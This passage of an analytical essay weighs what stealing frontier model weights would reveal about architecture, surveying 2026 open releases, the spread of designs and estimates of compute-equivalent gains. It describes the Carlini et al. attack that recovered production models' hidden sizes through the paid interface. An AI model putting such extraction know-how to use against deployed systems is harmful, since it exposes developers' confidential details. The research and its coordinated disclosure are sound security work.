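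Another participant estimates that, given only a list of named tensors, the work could take "anywhere between many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the model contains. The participant cites Google's Gemma, which took considerable effort to get working properly even though people had a paper and a faulty implementation.

The usual objection is that a thief who can take the weights can very likely take at least part of the code too. The person who made the estimate agrees and calls the weights-only scenario unrealistic. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone will need to do the reconstruction than about how difficult it would be.

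The public cases support the objection. Mixtral came with a parameter file, miqu with a full set of settings, and Gemma 3n with compiled instructions. A computer that runs a model needs the program and the settings as well as the weights. But these cases may not be typical. A stolen file that nobody could run would attract little attention, and a thief who reached only a storage server might find only checkpoints. The code on a machine may also be hard to read, as with Gemma 3n.

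The estimate of "many person-months" looks too high for a conventional design. People got Mixtral running in a weekend, but this doesn't prove the point, because they had its parameter file and code for a similar model. A thief would have that code too, along with code for many newer models. The thief could pick most of the missing settings from known lists and use the loss to check which choices were right. gpt-oss would take longer because of its modified SwiGLU, though its other parts were familiar.

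The upper estimate of a million person-years is hard to defend. That is 10,000 people working for a century, far more than any developer has spent on a model's architecture. The thief would also have an advantage over the inventors, who had to train new models to find out whether an idea worked. With the finished weights, the thief would see a low loss within minutes of a correct guess. A model with several secret operations might still take a skilled team many months, especially if the loss didn't clearly drop until every operation was right, though there is no public case to test this estimate against.

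AI coding agents should reduce the time further, because they can repeatedly propose a formula, run the model and read a score without supervision. Claude and Gemini were already useful for reading Gemma 3n's compiled instructions in 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. They would help most with known designs, whose published code they can adapt. For a new operation, they would still have to come up with the right idea, but they could test many more candidates. Each test needs enough hardware to run the model, which for Kimi K3 means holding 1.56 terabytes of weights, though a thief who planned to use the model would need that hardware anyway.

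## How much frontier architecture is already public

A thief gains little by working out a model's architecture from stolen weight files if a published paper already describes it. During 2026, developers published complete architectures of models that scored within a few points of the best closed ones, and rivals adopted one another's designs within months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose very little about the architecture of their flagship models. In October, Meta released the weights of a model it had previously offered only as a closed product, which is the nearest thing to a test of what closed developers keep secret.

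### Open releases in 2026

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has dated fact sheets for dozens of open-weight models. The table lists nine of the larger ones from 2026.

| Released | Model and developer | Total and active parameters (billions) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | GLM-5, Z.ai | 744 and 40 | MLA with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) |
| April 24 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 and 49 | Compressed attention |
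| June 4 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA | 550 and 55 | 48 Mamba-2 layers, which have a fixed-size memory, and 12 GQA layers |
| July 15 | Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab | 975 and 41 | GQA, with five windowed layers for each full one |
| July 27 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2,800 and 104 | KDA and MLA |
| August 28 | Hy4-preview, Tencent | 770 and 49 | MLA with DSA |
| September 21 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi | 1,020 and 42 | GQA, with six windowed layers for each full one |
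| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, Meta | 816 and 42 | GQA, with three windowed layers for each full one |
| November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 2,800 and 104 | KDA, and MLA with DSA |

All nine models are mixtures of experts. They differ mainly in how they reduce the computation that attention requires over long texts. Moonshot and NVIDIA replaced most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. Z.ai, Tencent and DeepSeek kept attention in every layer but applied it to selected or compressed tokens. Xiaomi, Thinking Machines Lab and Meta limited attention in most layers to a short window. Full attention in every layer has become unusual at this scale, though Moonshot still used it in June for Kimi K2.7 Code.

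Anyone can study these designs in full, but the releases don't show which one is best, because the developers also used different data and amounts of compute.

### The distance from closed models

The company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In July, Kimi K3 scored within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on this index, at about a third of the cost per task. A month earlier, the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had trailed Claude Fable 5 by 51 to 60, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). On October 23, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models, 12 days before Moonshot released the model's weights.

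Scores from different months are hard to compare because the company revises the index. Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 in April, and its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 51 in July. Yet The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2* reports an eight-point gain, so the April model would have scored about 43 on the July version of the index.

Measuring the gap in months avoids part of this problem. Three analyses did so and got quite different answers:

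- Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) covers January to May 2026 and uses a composite of many benchmarks. It treats a closed model as equal to an open one unless the closed model is significantly better, which tends to shorten the gap.
- yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 matched a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By this measure, the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since narrowed.
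- *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. By this measure, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to ability, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Even on the private benchmarks, models with public designs match the closed frontier of early 2026.

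### What the closed developers disclose

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 says it contains no details about the architecture, "including model size". OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes the statement about architecture and a similar one from Google's report on PaLM 2.

Google disclosed slightly more in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, which describes the models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers but doesn't give their size or number of experts. By April 2026, Anthropic had not confirmed that any production Claude model uses this architecture, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's website and so a weak source. Giles, in *Extending Raschka's GPT-2*, describes the use of experts in Claude and ChatGPT as a widespread rumor.

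Moonshot, by contrast, publishes files that show the width of every matrix in Kimi K3. A copied checkpoint of a closed flagship model would therefore reveal basic facts that outsiders can now only guess, such as how many parameters it has.

### How four designs spread

Developers adopt published designs quickly. The table lists an early adopter for each of four designs covered in the sections on attention, expert routing and layer connections.

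| Design | First described | Early adopter elsewhere | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Z.ai, in GLM-5, February 12, 2026 | About 4½ months |
| Constrained hyper-connections (mHC) | DeepSeek, December 2025 | Motif Technologies, in Motif 3 Beta, July 21, 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | Moonshot, October 2025 | Upstage, in Solar Open 2, July 22, 2026 | Just under 9 months |
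| Latent experts (LatentMoE) | NVIDIA, December 2025 | Moonshot, in Kimi K3, July 27, 2026 | About 7 months |

These intervals overstate the delay, because a developer has to choose an architecture before a training run that can last months.

DSA has spread furthest. By the end of November 2026, at least six developers besides DeepSeek had released models with it: Z.ai, Tencent, NaiveAI, Mistral, Moonshot and Baidu. Several changed it. In GLM-5.2, released in June, Z.ai ran the indexer in one layer and reused its selection in the next three. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did something similar three months later. NaiveAI built DSA on GQA instead of MLA.

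The gallery also makes clear which version Moonshot chose for Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3's 24 MLA layers cache 576 numbers each per token, or 27 KiB in total at 16 bits. Raschka lists 33 KiB for K3.1 Pro. The other 6 KiB is exactly what one 128-number indexer key per layer would need:

24 × 128 × 2 = 6,144 bytes

Moonshot therefore kept MLA's compressed vectors and added an indexer beside them, as DeepSeek had done.

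DeepSeek's paper built on hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024. After Motif, Z.ai used four-stream mHC in GLM-5.3-Flash on August 26, and Tencent used a variant called identity hyper-connections in Hy4-preview two days later.

Upstage, a South Korean company, released Solar Open 2 five days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Like K3, it has three KDA layers for each attention layer, no position encoding and a context of a million tokens. Upstage could do this because Moonshot had described KDA the year before, with its much smaller Kimi Linear model. Ant Group followed with Ling 3.0 Flash on August 4, and Z.ai with GLM-5.3-Flash.

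Latent experts spread from an American company, NVIDIA, to a Chinese one, Moonshot, and then back to American developers. NVIDIA used them in Nemotron 3 Super in March and Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. According to Raschka's *Latent MoE*, NVIDIA shortened the expert vectors to a quarter of the hidden size, while Moonshot shortened them to half. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Marin Mochi, a 535-billion-parameter model released on November 17, also shorten them to half. Raschka's *Blog and Notes* calls this exchange between American and Chinese developers a feedback loop.

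Some recent models are built largely from other companies' ideas. GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's MLA, DSA and mHC. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, whose base model came out on November 5, uses DeepSeek's heavily compressed attention in 37 layers and MLA with DSA in the other six. It also uses mHC and latent experts.

All these adopters had papers to work from, and usually code. Their speed shows how quickly a well-explained design can spread, but reconstructing the same design from tensors would take longer. Adoption also gives outsiders evidence that a design works at more than one company, which a single stolen checkpoint can't provide.

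### Muse Spark before and after its release

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, as its first model without open weights. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Meta said it could match its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta credited changes to the architecture, optimization and data but didn't say what they were.

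By July 10, Meta still hadn't published Muse Spark's parameter count, layer count, hidden size, tokenizer, expert routing, training token count or a full account of its training data. systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* (2026) lists these gaps and describes even the claim that the model had experts as speculation.

The first clue to Muse Spark's design came from a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on August 10. It has 30 billion parameters and no experts. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes an attention pattern that repeats through all 52 layers: three layers with a 2,048-token window and RoPE, then one full-attention layer with NoPE. Hugging Face adds that the queries and keys are normalized and the attention output is gated. Muse Spark has the same pattern, so Meta had effectively published that part of its flagship's design two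 months early.

On October 15, Meta released the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion active parameters and a context of a million tokens. The files contain the answers to the first five of the seven questions that were open in July. The other two were about training tokens and training data, which weight files don't record.

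Most of the components were familiar. Several had already appeared together in Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that the American start-up Arcee AI released on January 27, ten weeks before Muse Spark launched.

| Component of Muse Spark Open | Public example |
|---|---|
| 256 experts per layer, with 8 selected per token | GLM-5, February 2026 |
| No shared expert | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
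| Experts that work on a shortened vector (4,096 numbers instead of 8,192) | Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 |
| Three windowed layers for each full layer | Trinity Large, January 2026 |
| No position encoding in the full layers | Trinity Large |
| Gate on the attention output | Trinity Large |
| Normalized queries and keys | Trinity Large; without a learned scale, as in Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer in August 2026 |
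| Normalization of each expert's output before the weighted sum | Kimi K3, July 2026, normalizes the sum instead |
| Learned gates on the residual connections | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026, has a related design with four gated branches |

The features in the last two rows are the most likely to have been known only to Meta, and both look like variations on known ideas. Someone who had guessed in April that Muse Spark was Trinity Large with latent experts would have been close, but nobody outside Meta could have known that this guess was better than many others. The files mainly revealed which of the public options Meta had picked.

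The published figures are enough to work out at least one further dimension. If each expert is 4,096 wide, the experts in all 62 layers have:

62 × 256 × 3 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 799 billion parameters

That leaves 17 billion parameters for everything else, which is plausible. An expert width of 3,072 would leave 217 billion, far too many for attention and embeddings.

Meta's closed design was behind the open ones in how compactly it stored the key-value cache. Raschka lists a cache of 248 KiB per token at 16 bits, or 4 KiB in each of the 62 layers. This equals eight key-value heads of width 128, the conventional arrangement that DeepSeek used as its baseline. Once the text is longer than the window, only the 16 full-attention layers keep adding to the cache. If all layers have the same number of key-value heads, as in Muse Glimmer, the growing part is 64 KiB per token, compared with 27 KiB in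 Kimi K3 and 9.6 KiB in DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the same precision. At 1,048,576 tokens, the three caches would take 69, 29 and 10 gigabytes.

This is one case, and Meta wasn't the leader. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 only tied with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, so there is little reason to expect its architecture to be ahead of public ones. By the time of the release, Meta also had a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Artificial Analysis covered on September 2, but it shares a base model with the open version, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). A larger gap in the evidence is that the April model may have had a different architecture from version 1.2.

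### gpt-oss as a second case

OpenAI, which was closer to the lead, made a similar disclosure when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the models were trained with the company's "most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques" and that the larger one scores close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on core reasoning tests.

The announcement compares the model's alternating full and windowed attention to the pattern in GPT-3, a 2020 model. GQA, RoPE and mixture-of-experts layers were all standard by 2025. The less familiar parts were the learned attention sinks, which had a public precursor from 2023, and the modified SwiGLU function.

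gpt-oss is weaker evidence than Muse Spark about what a closed flagship contains. OpenAI designed it to be given away, whereas Meta built Muse Spark to compete with the best closed models. OpenAI's statement is also about training techniques, and a company can apply its best training methods to an ordinary architecture. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, whose architecture it didn't publish.

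Still, each of the two disclosures showed that a company with large research teams and private experiments had built a competitive model mostly from parts that others had already described.

### What gets out of closed models

A closed model's answers can reveal a little about its architecture. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden size of production models through the ordinary paid interface.

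The method relies on the last step of a transformer. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, the output matrix turns 2,880 numbers into 201,088 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Every set of scores is a combination of the same 2,880 patterns, so counting the independent patterns gives the hidden size.

Carlini and colleagues first checked the method on six open models and came within one of the true hidden size for five of them. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. They then found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $20, they also recovered those models' entire output matrices, apart from an unknown mixing of the columns. Finding the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200.

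They told the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive.

A reader can infer little about the rest of a model from its hidden size alone. gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b both have a hidden size of 2,880, although gpt-oss-120b has more than five times as many parameters. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both have a hidden size of 7,168 but very different attention layers.

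Specifications also leak before release. In a demonstration in OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss, the model is asked to find leaked details about itself. After 28 calls to a browsing tool, it finds an article, published before the official release, that correctly gave 36 layers, 128 experts and 4 active experts.

People also carry knowledge between companies. OpenAI lists Shengjia Zhao among the contributors to gpt-oss, but by the time it came out, he was chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which later built Muse Spark. This isn't evidence that anyone passed on confidential designs. A researcher who changes jobs still remembers which ideas worked and which failed, and the failures don't appear in any checkpoint. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, is about protecting such knowledge.

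### What the strongest models might contain

Developers chose to publish every design described above. A company whose architecture gave it a large lead would have good reason to keep that architecture secret, so the public record may leave out the designs that matter most.

Some people at the leading companies evidently think their companies have such secrets. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for protecting algorithmic secrets, a term that covers the training recipe as well as the architecture. He is in a position to know what his company has, though he also has a commercial interest in keeping it private. Raschka responded on December 1 that frontier models owe much to publicly shared research. Both can be right, because a closed model could be built mostly from public parts and still have one important part that isn't public.

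Benchmark scores can't settle whether hidden architectures exist. A closed model may be ahead because of compute, to which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier, and an open model may keep up despite a worse architecture because its developer trained it on a stronger model's answers. Kimi K3's score shows that public designs were good enough to come within a few points of the best released model in July. It is not evidence about models that companies had built but not released.

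Looped transformers are one example of how a design might be public even when no large model is documented as using it. They run some of their layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. Raschka discussed them in connection with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two pieces in September 2026. Whether or not Astra works this way, Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model released on July 21, already ran the same 22 layers twice. By late November, Thinking Machines Lab had released a looped model with 26 billion parameters, Inkling 2 Mini, and Z.ai had applied the idea at a much larger scale in GLM-5.4. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token passes through 106 layers in total.

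A loop like Nanbeige's would be easy to miss in stolen files. The tensors would show 22 ordinary layers, and only the config or the code would reveal that the model runs them twice. A thief who suspected a loop could test for it by measuring the loss, and the public examples now make thieves much more likely to suspect one.

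## How much of a lead architecture accounts for

A rival's architecture is worth copying only if it beats the best published design. Researchers usually measure that advantage by how much training compute it saves. Most architectural changes save less than half the compute, but the transformer saved far more. A stolen design could therefore be worth a few months of progress, or several years if it contains an improvement comparable to the transformer.

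### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a gain of 2×.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow the gain to depend on the size of the training run. If f is the gain, these two runs perform equally well:

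old method with compute C

new method with compute C / f(C)

A "method" here means everything except compute, so it includes the optimizer and the amount of data as well as the architecture.

If f is the same at every scale, developers can measure it on small models. If f grows with C, tests on small models understate how much a design helps at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a mixture of experts has a gain of 1.1× in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4× in a run of 10²⁵.

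The measure leaves out the memory and computation needed to run the finished model. GQA, MLA and DeepSeek's compressed attention mainly reduce these on long texts, so they could be very useful even with a gain of 1×.

### Testing one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much training compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

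| Change | Gain | Visible in a checkpoint and config? |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87× | Usually |
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD, a simpler one | 1.67× | No |
| RoPE instead of adding fixed sine and cosine values to the embeddings | 1.44× | Usually |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17× | Usually |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09× | Usually |
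| Best of three learning-rate schedules instead of the worst | Under 1.05× | No |

Together, the changes improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. For a modern transformer compared with an early one, that product is 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before transformers. In that comparison, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

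One likely reason is that the parts of a modern design work well together. Putting a single old part into it can hurt performance more than that part did in the old design, so the test overstates the benefit of the modern replacement. Someone who listed the components of a stolen model and multiplied their published gains would probably overestimate the total gain for the same reason.

The measured gains are uncertain. Curves fitted to many training runs give 1.33× and 7.9×, while single runs give 2.7× and 5.9×.

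Mixtures of experts are hard to test at this size, so the team took a gain of 2× from earlier studies. They treat it as an upper estimate because some comparisons found much smaller gains.

### The two largest gains

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see how their losses fell with more compute. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The team set that part at 1.9 and fitted the rest with a power law:

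loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so doubling the compute cut the avoidable loss by 6.2 percent in the transformer and 4.5 percent in the LSTM. This difference compounds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The early transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later changes to the transformer helped about equally at every size tested.

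Another gain that depended on scale came from balancing model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model in that study.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM:

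| Source of the gain | Estimated gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included, with MoE | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two rows together account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360), or 88 percent.

Someone copying a model could learn only part of this from a checkpoint. The tensors would show that the model is a transformer, but not how its size was balanced against its training data, because the files contain the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. The last row includes most of the architectural changes between 2017 and 2023, and their combined gain is less than 3×.

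These results are a weak guide to current models. The largest transformer in the tests had 29 million parameters, about 1/3,600 of Kimi K3's active parameter count. The training texts were 128 tokens long, so attention designs for long texts couldn't have helped. The study also covers methods only up to 2023, before MLA, KDA, constrained hyper-connections and latent experts.

The extrapolation covers a more than ten-thousandfold increase in compute, so small errors in the exponents greatly affect the total. When the team changed the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the total.

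### Kimi K3's gain over K2

For newer designs, the closest figure comes from Moonshot itself, which says that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

The 2.5× gain covers both the architecture and the training recipe. Moonshot's experiments with attention residuals gave a 1.25× gain, which would leave 2× for everything else if the gains multiplied. That remainder includes KDA and latent experts, which are easy to see in the files, as well as training changes that aren't. If architecture accounted for half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, its share would be √2.5, or about 1.6×.

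Moonshot has an incentive to report a high figure, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison without its data. Even so, 2.5× is less than the 3× that researchers often use as the average yearly rate of progress.

### Converting gains into months

A design's advantage shrinks as competitors find improvements of their own. The time they would need to make up for a given gain is roughly:

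t = ln(gain) / ln(annual progress)

Annual progress is the factor by which methods improve in a year. If annual progress is 3×, the time t needed for a 2.5× gain is ln 2.5 / ln 3 = 0.916 / 1.099 = 0.83 years, or 10 months.

| Gain | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× (attention residuals) | 2.4 months | 1.5 months | 1 month |
| 2× (upper estimate for MoE) | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3 months |
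| 2.5× (K3 over K2, with its recipe) | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 352× (LSTM to transformer) | 5.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |

The lowest rate, 2.8× a year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use this study. The 6× rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 analysis by Ho and a different group of colleagues. The 16× rate is a fast case, in line with signs that progress has sped up.

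In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. This suggests that a rate of efficiency improvement measured up to 2023 could be out of date. OpenAI may also have used more compute, though, so efficiency didn't necessarily improve seven times as fast.

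All of these rates are uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, give the 95 percent interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× as 1.5× to 64×. A gain of 2.5× would be worth 27 months at the low end of that interval and less than three months at the high end. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some such estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten if their assumptions were relaxed.

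The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers whose efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers of the same size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000×. Without the transformer's 352×, about 63× remains, or around 1.5× a year. If progress between such large steps is that slow, matching a 2.5× gain would take more than two years.

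The conversion also assumes that competitors don't find the same idea. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight's shelf life depends on both when something better replaces it and when someone else discovers it. A company that publishes the idea can end the advantage much sooner than the formula predicts.

### Subtracting what is public

The value of a secret architecture is its gain over the best published one. Suppose the secret architecture has a 3× gain over a standard 2023 transformer, and the best published one has a 2.5× gain. Copying the secret one would add 3 / 2.5 = 1.2×, which equals two months of progress at 3× a year.

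Kimi K3 shows how quickly this remainder can shrink. A month before Moonshot released K3's checkpoint, KDA had already been public for eight months and latent experts for about six. Someone who stole the checkpoint then would have learned K3's exact dimensions and how Moonshot had combined the parts, which everyone could download a month later.

Muse Spark was also mostly made of familiar parts. The two cases suggest that a thief shouldn't count on finding a large unpublished gain.

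### Kaplan's statement on algorithmic progress

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to OpenAI, which had published similar data two weeks earlier.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan attributes most of the growth in model capabilities over the past few years to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

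"Algorithmic progress" usually means everything that makes better use of compute, and architecture is only one part of it. Kaplan's examples include large gains that probably had little to do with architecture. Stealing an architecture may therefore be less valuable than the importance of algorithms suggests.

A better architecture normally lowers the pretraining loss, which is how DeepSeek and others tested the designs in earlier sections. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279. Yet their scores on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. OpenAI's models show the same pattern:

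| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss but gained only 10 points. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Someone who stole o3's weights would have benefited from that training, but the shapes of its tensors wouldn't have shown how OpenAI did it.

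Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these comparisons are limited because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test setups. Neither problem affects comparisons among the three Sonnet models' losses.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about 10× in pretraining compute, far more than the 2.5× for K3. At 3× a year, a 10× gain equals 25 months of progress. Architecture can contribute to this gain indirectly, because a model that generates text more cheaply can be trained on more problems for the same money. A low pretraining gain may therefore understate the value of the attention designs in K3 and DeepSeek-V4.

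Pretraining also improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Architecture may explain part of that drop, along with better data, larger models or longer training. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that the year's pretraining improvements were equivalent to using about 3× the compute. He also notes that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

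### Data or model design?

Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of data from that of the model. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained different combinations, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages.

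Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Better data gave a gain of 12.0×, and better model recipes gave 3.7×. The recipes include optimizers and learning rates, so architecture alone accounts for less than 3.7×.

Again, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions gave about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year, while the product is 44×.

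*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar argument by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, so Qwen3's higher scores may not come from a better design. A thief who copied Qwen3's architecture but trained it on Llama 2's data would lose much of the advantage.

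Gundlach and colleagues use a much lower estimate for data, at most 3×. The figures may differ because they measure different things. Text that resembles benchmark questions can raise benchmark scores much more than it lowers the loss on general text.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design is unimportant. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they need good data, while large models may benefit more from a lot of data. Much of the work on models has also gone into making large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment with 10¹⁹ operations can't measure that benefit because its runs are too small to fail in those ways.

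### Two views of stolen weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects thieves to learn little about AI research from a checkpoint. "Stealing weights reveals the model architecture but not much else," he writes. The main exception he allows is that a thief might extract trade secrets from a model trained on a company's internal documents. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets directly.

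Banerjee calls his post hastily written, and a reader disagrees with parts of it. The reader doubts that current models know how their developers trained them, so asking them about it may not work. But the reader thinks the architecture itself could provide useful insights, and that a thief might be able to infer some of the training data from the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, say that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. They consider some insights more valuable than any single model. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a new training method or a more efficient architecture can improve every model a developer builds afterward. Using such an insight requires enough compute, data and skilled engineers, though a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them.

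RAND's main example of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained. But it is also a good example for Banerjee, because a model's tensors don't describe the feedback or the training procedure. RAND's argument for protecting insights therefore extends well beyond those that weight files reveal.

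Banerjee and RAND both accept that the files show the architecture. They differ in emphasis because Banerjee considers what thieves get from weights, while RAND considers what they could do with any secret, including one from a conversation or a code repository. For weights alone, Banerjee's answer seems closer to the evidence on released models, but it would be wrong for a model whose architecture contained a large unpublished improvement.

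Companies act as if research information is valuable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't tell how much of the missing information concerns architecture, so this is evidence about the value of Anthropic's research in general.

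A stolen model can also help a thief do research even if the thief learns nothing about its design. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a thief could use just by running it.

### A secret as large as the transformer

The strongest case for valuing architecture highly is that a company may have found something like the next transformer. At 2023 budgets, the estimated gain of 352× equals about 64 months of progress at 3× a year. Even a 5 percent chance of that gain is worth 3.2 months on average, more than the certain two months in the earlier example.

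Such a discovery could also leak easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the transformer's central idea is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Someone who found the tensors of an equally new design would first have to work out the calculation that uses them, but that would take little work compared with the years of progress gained.

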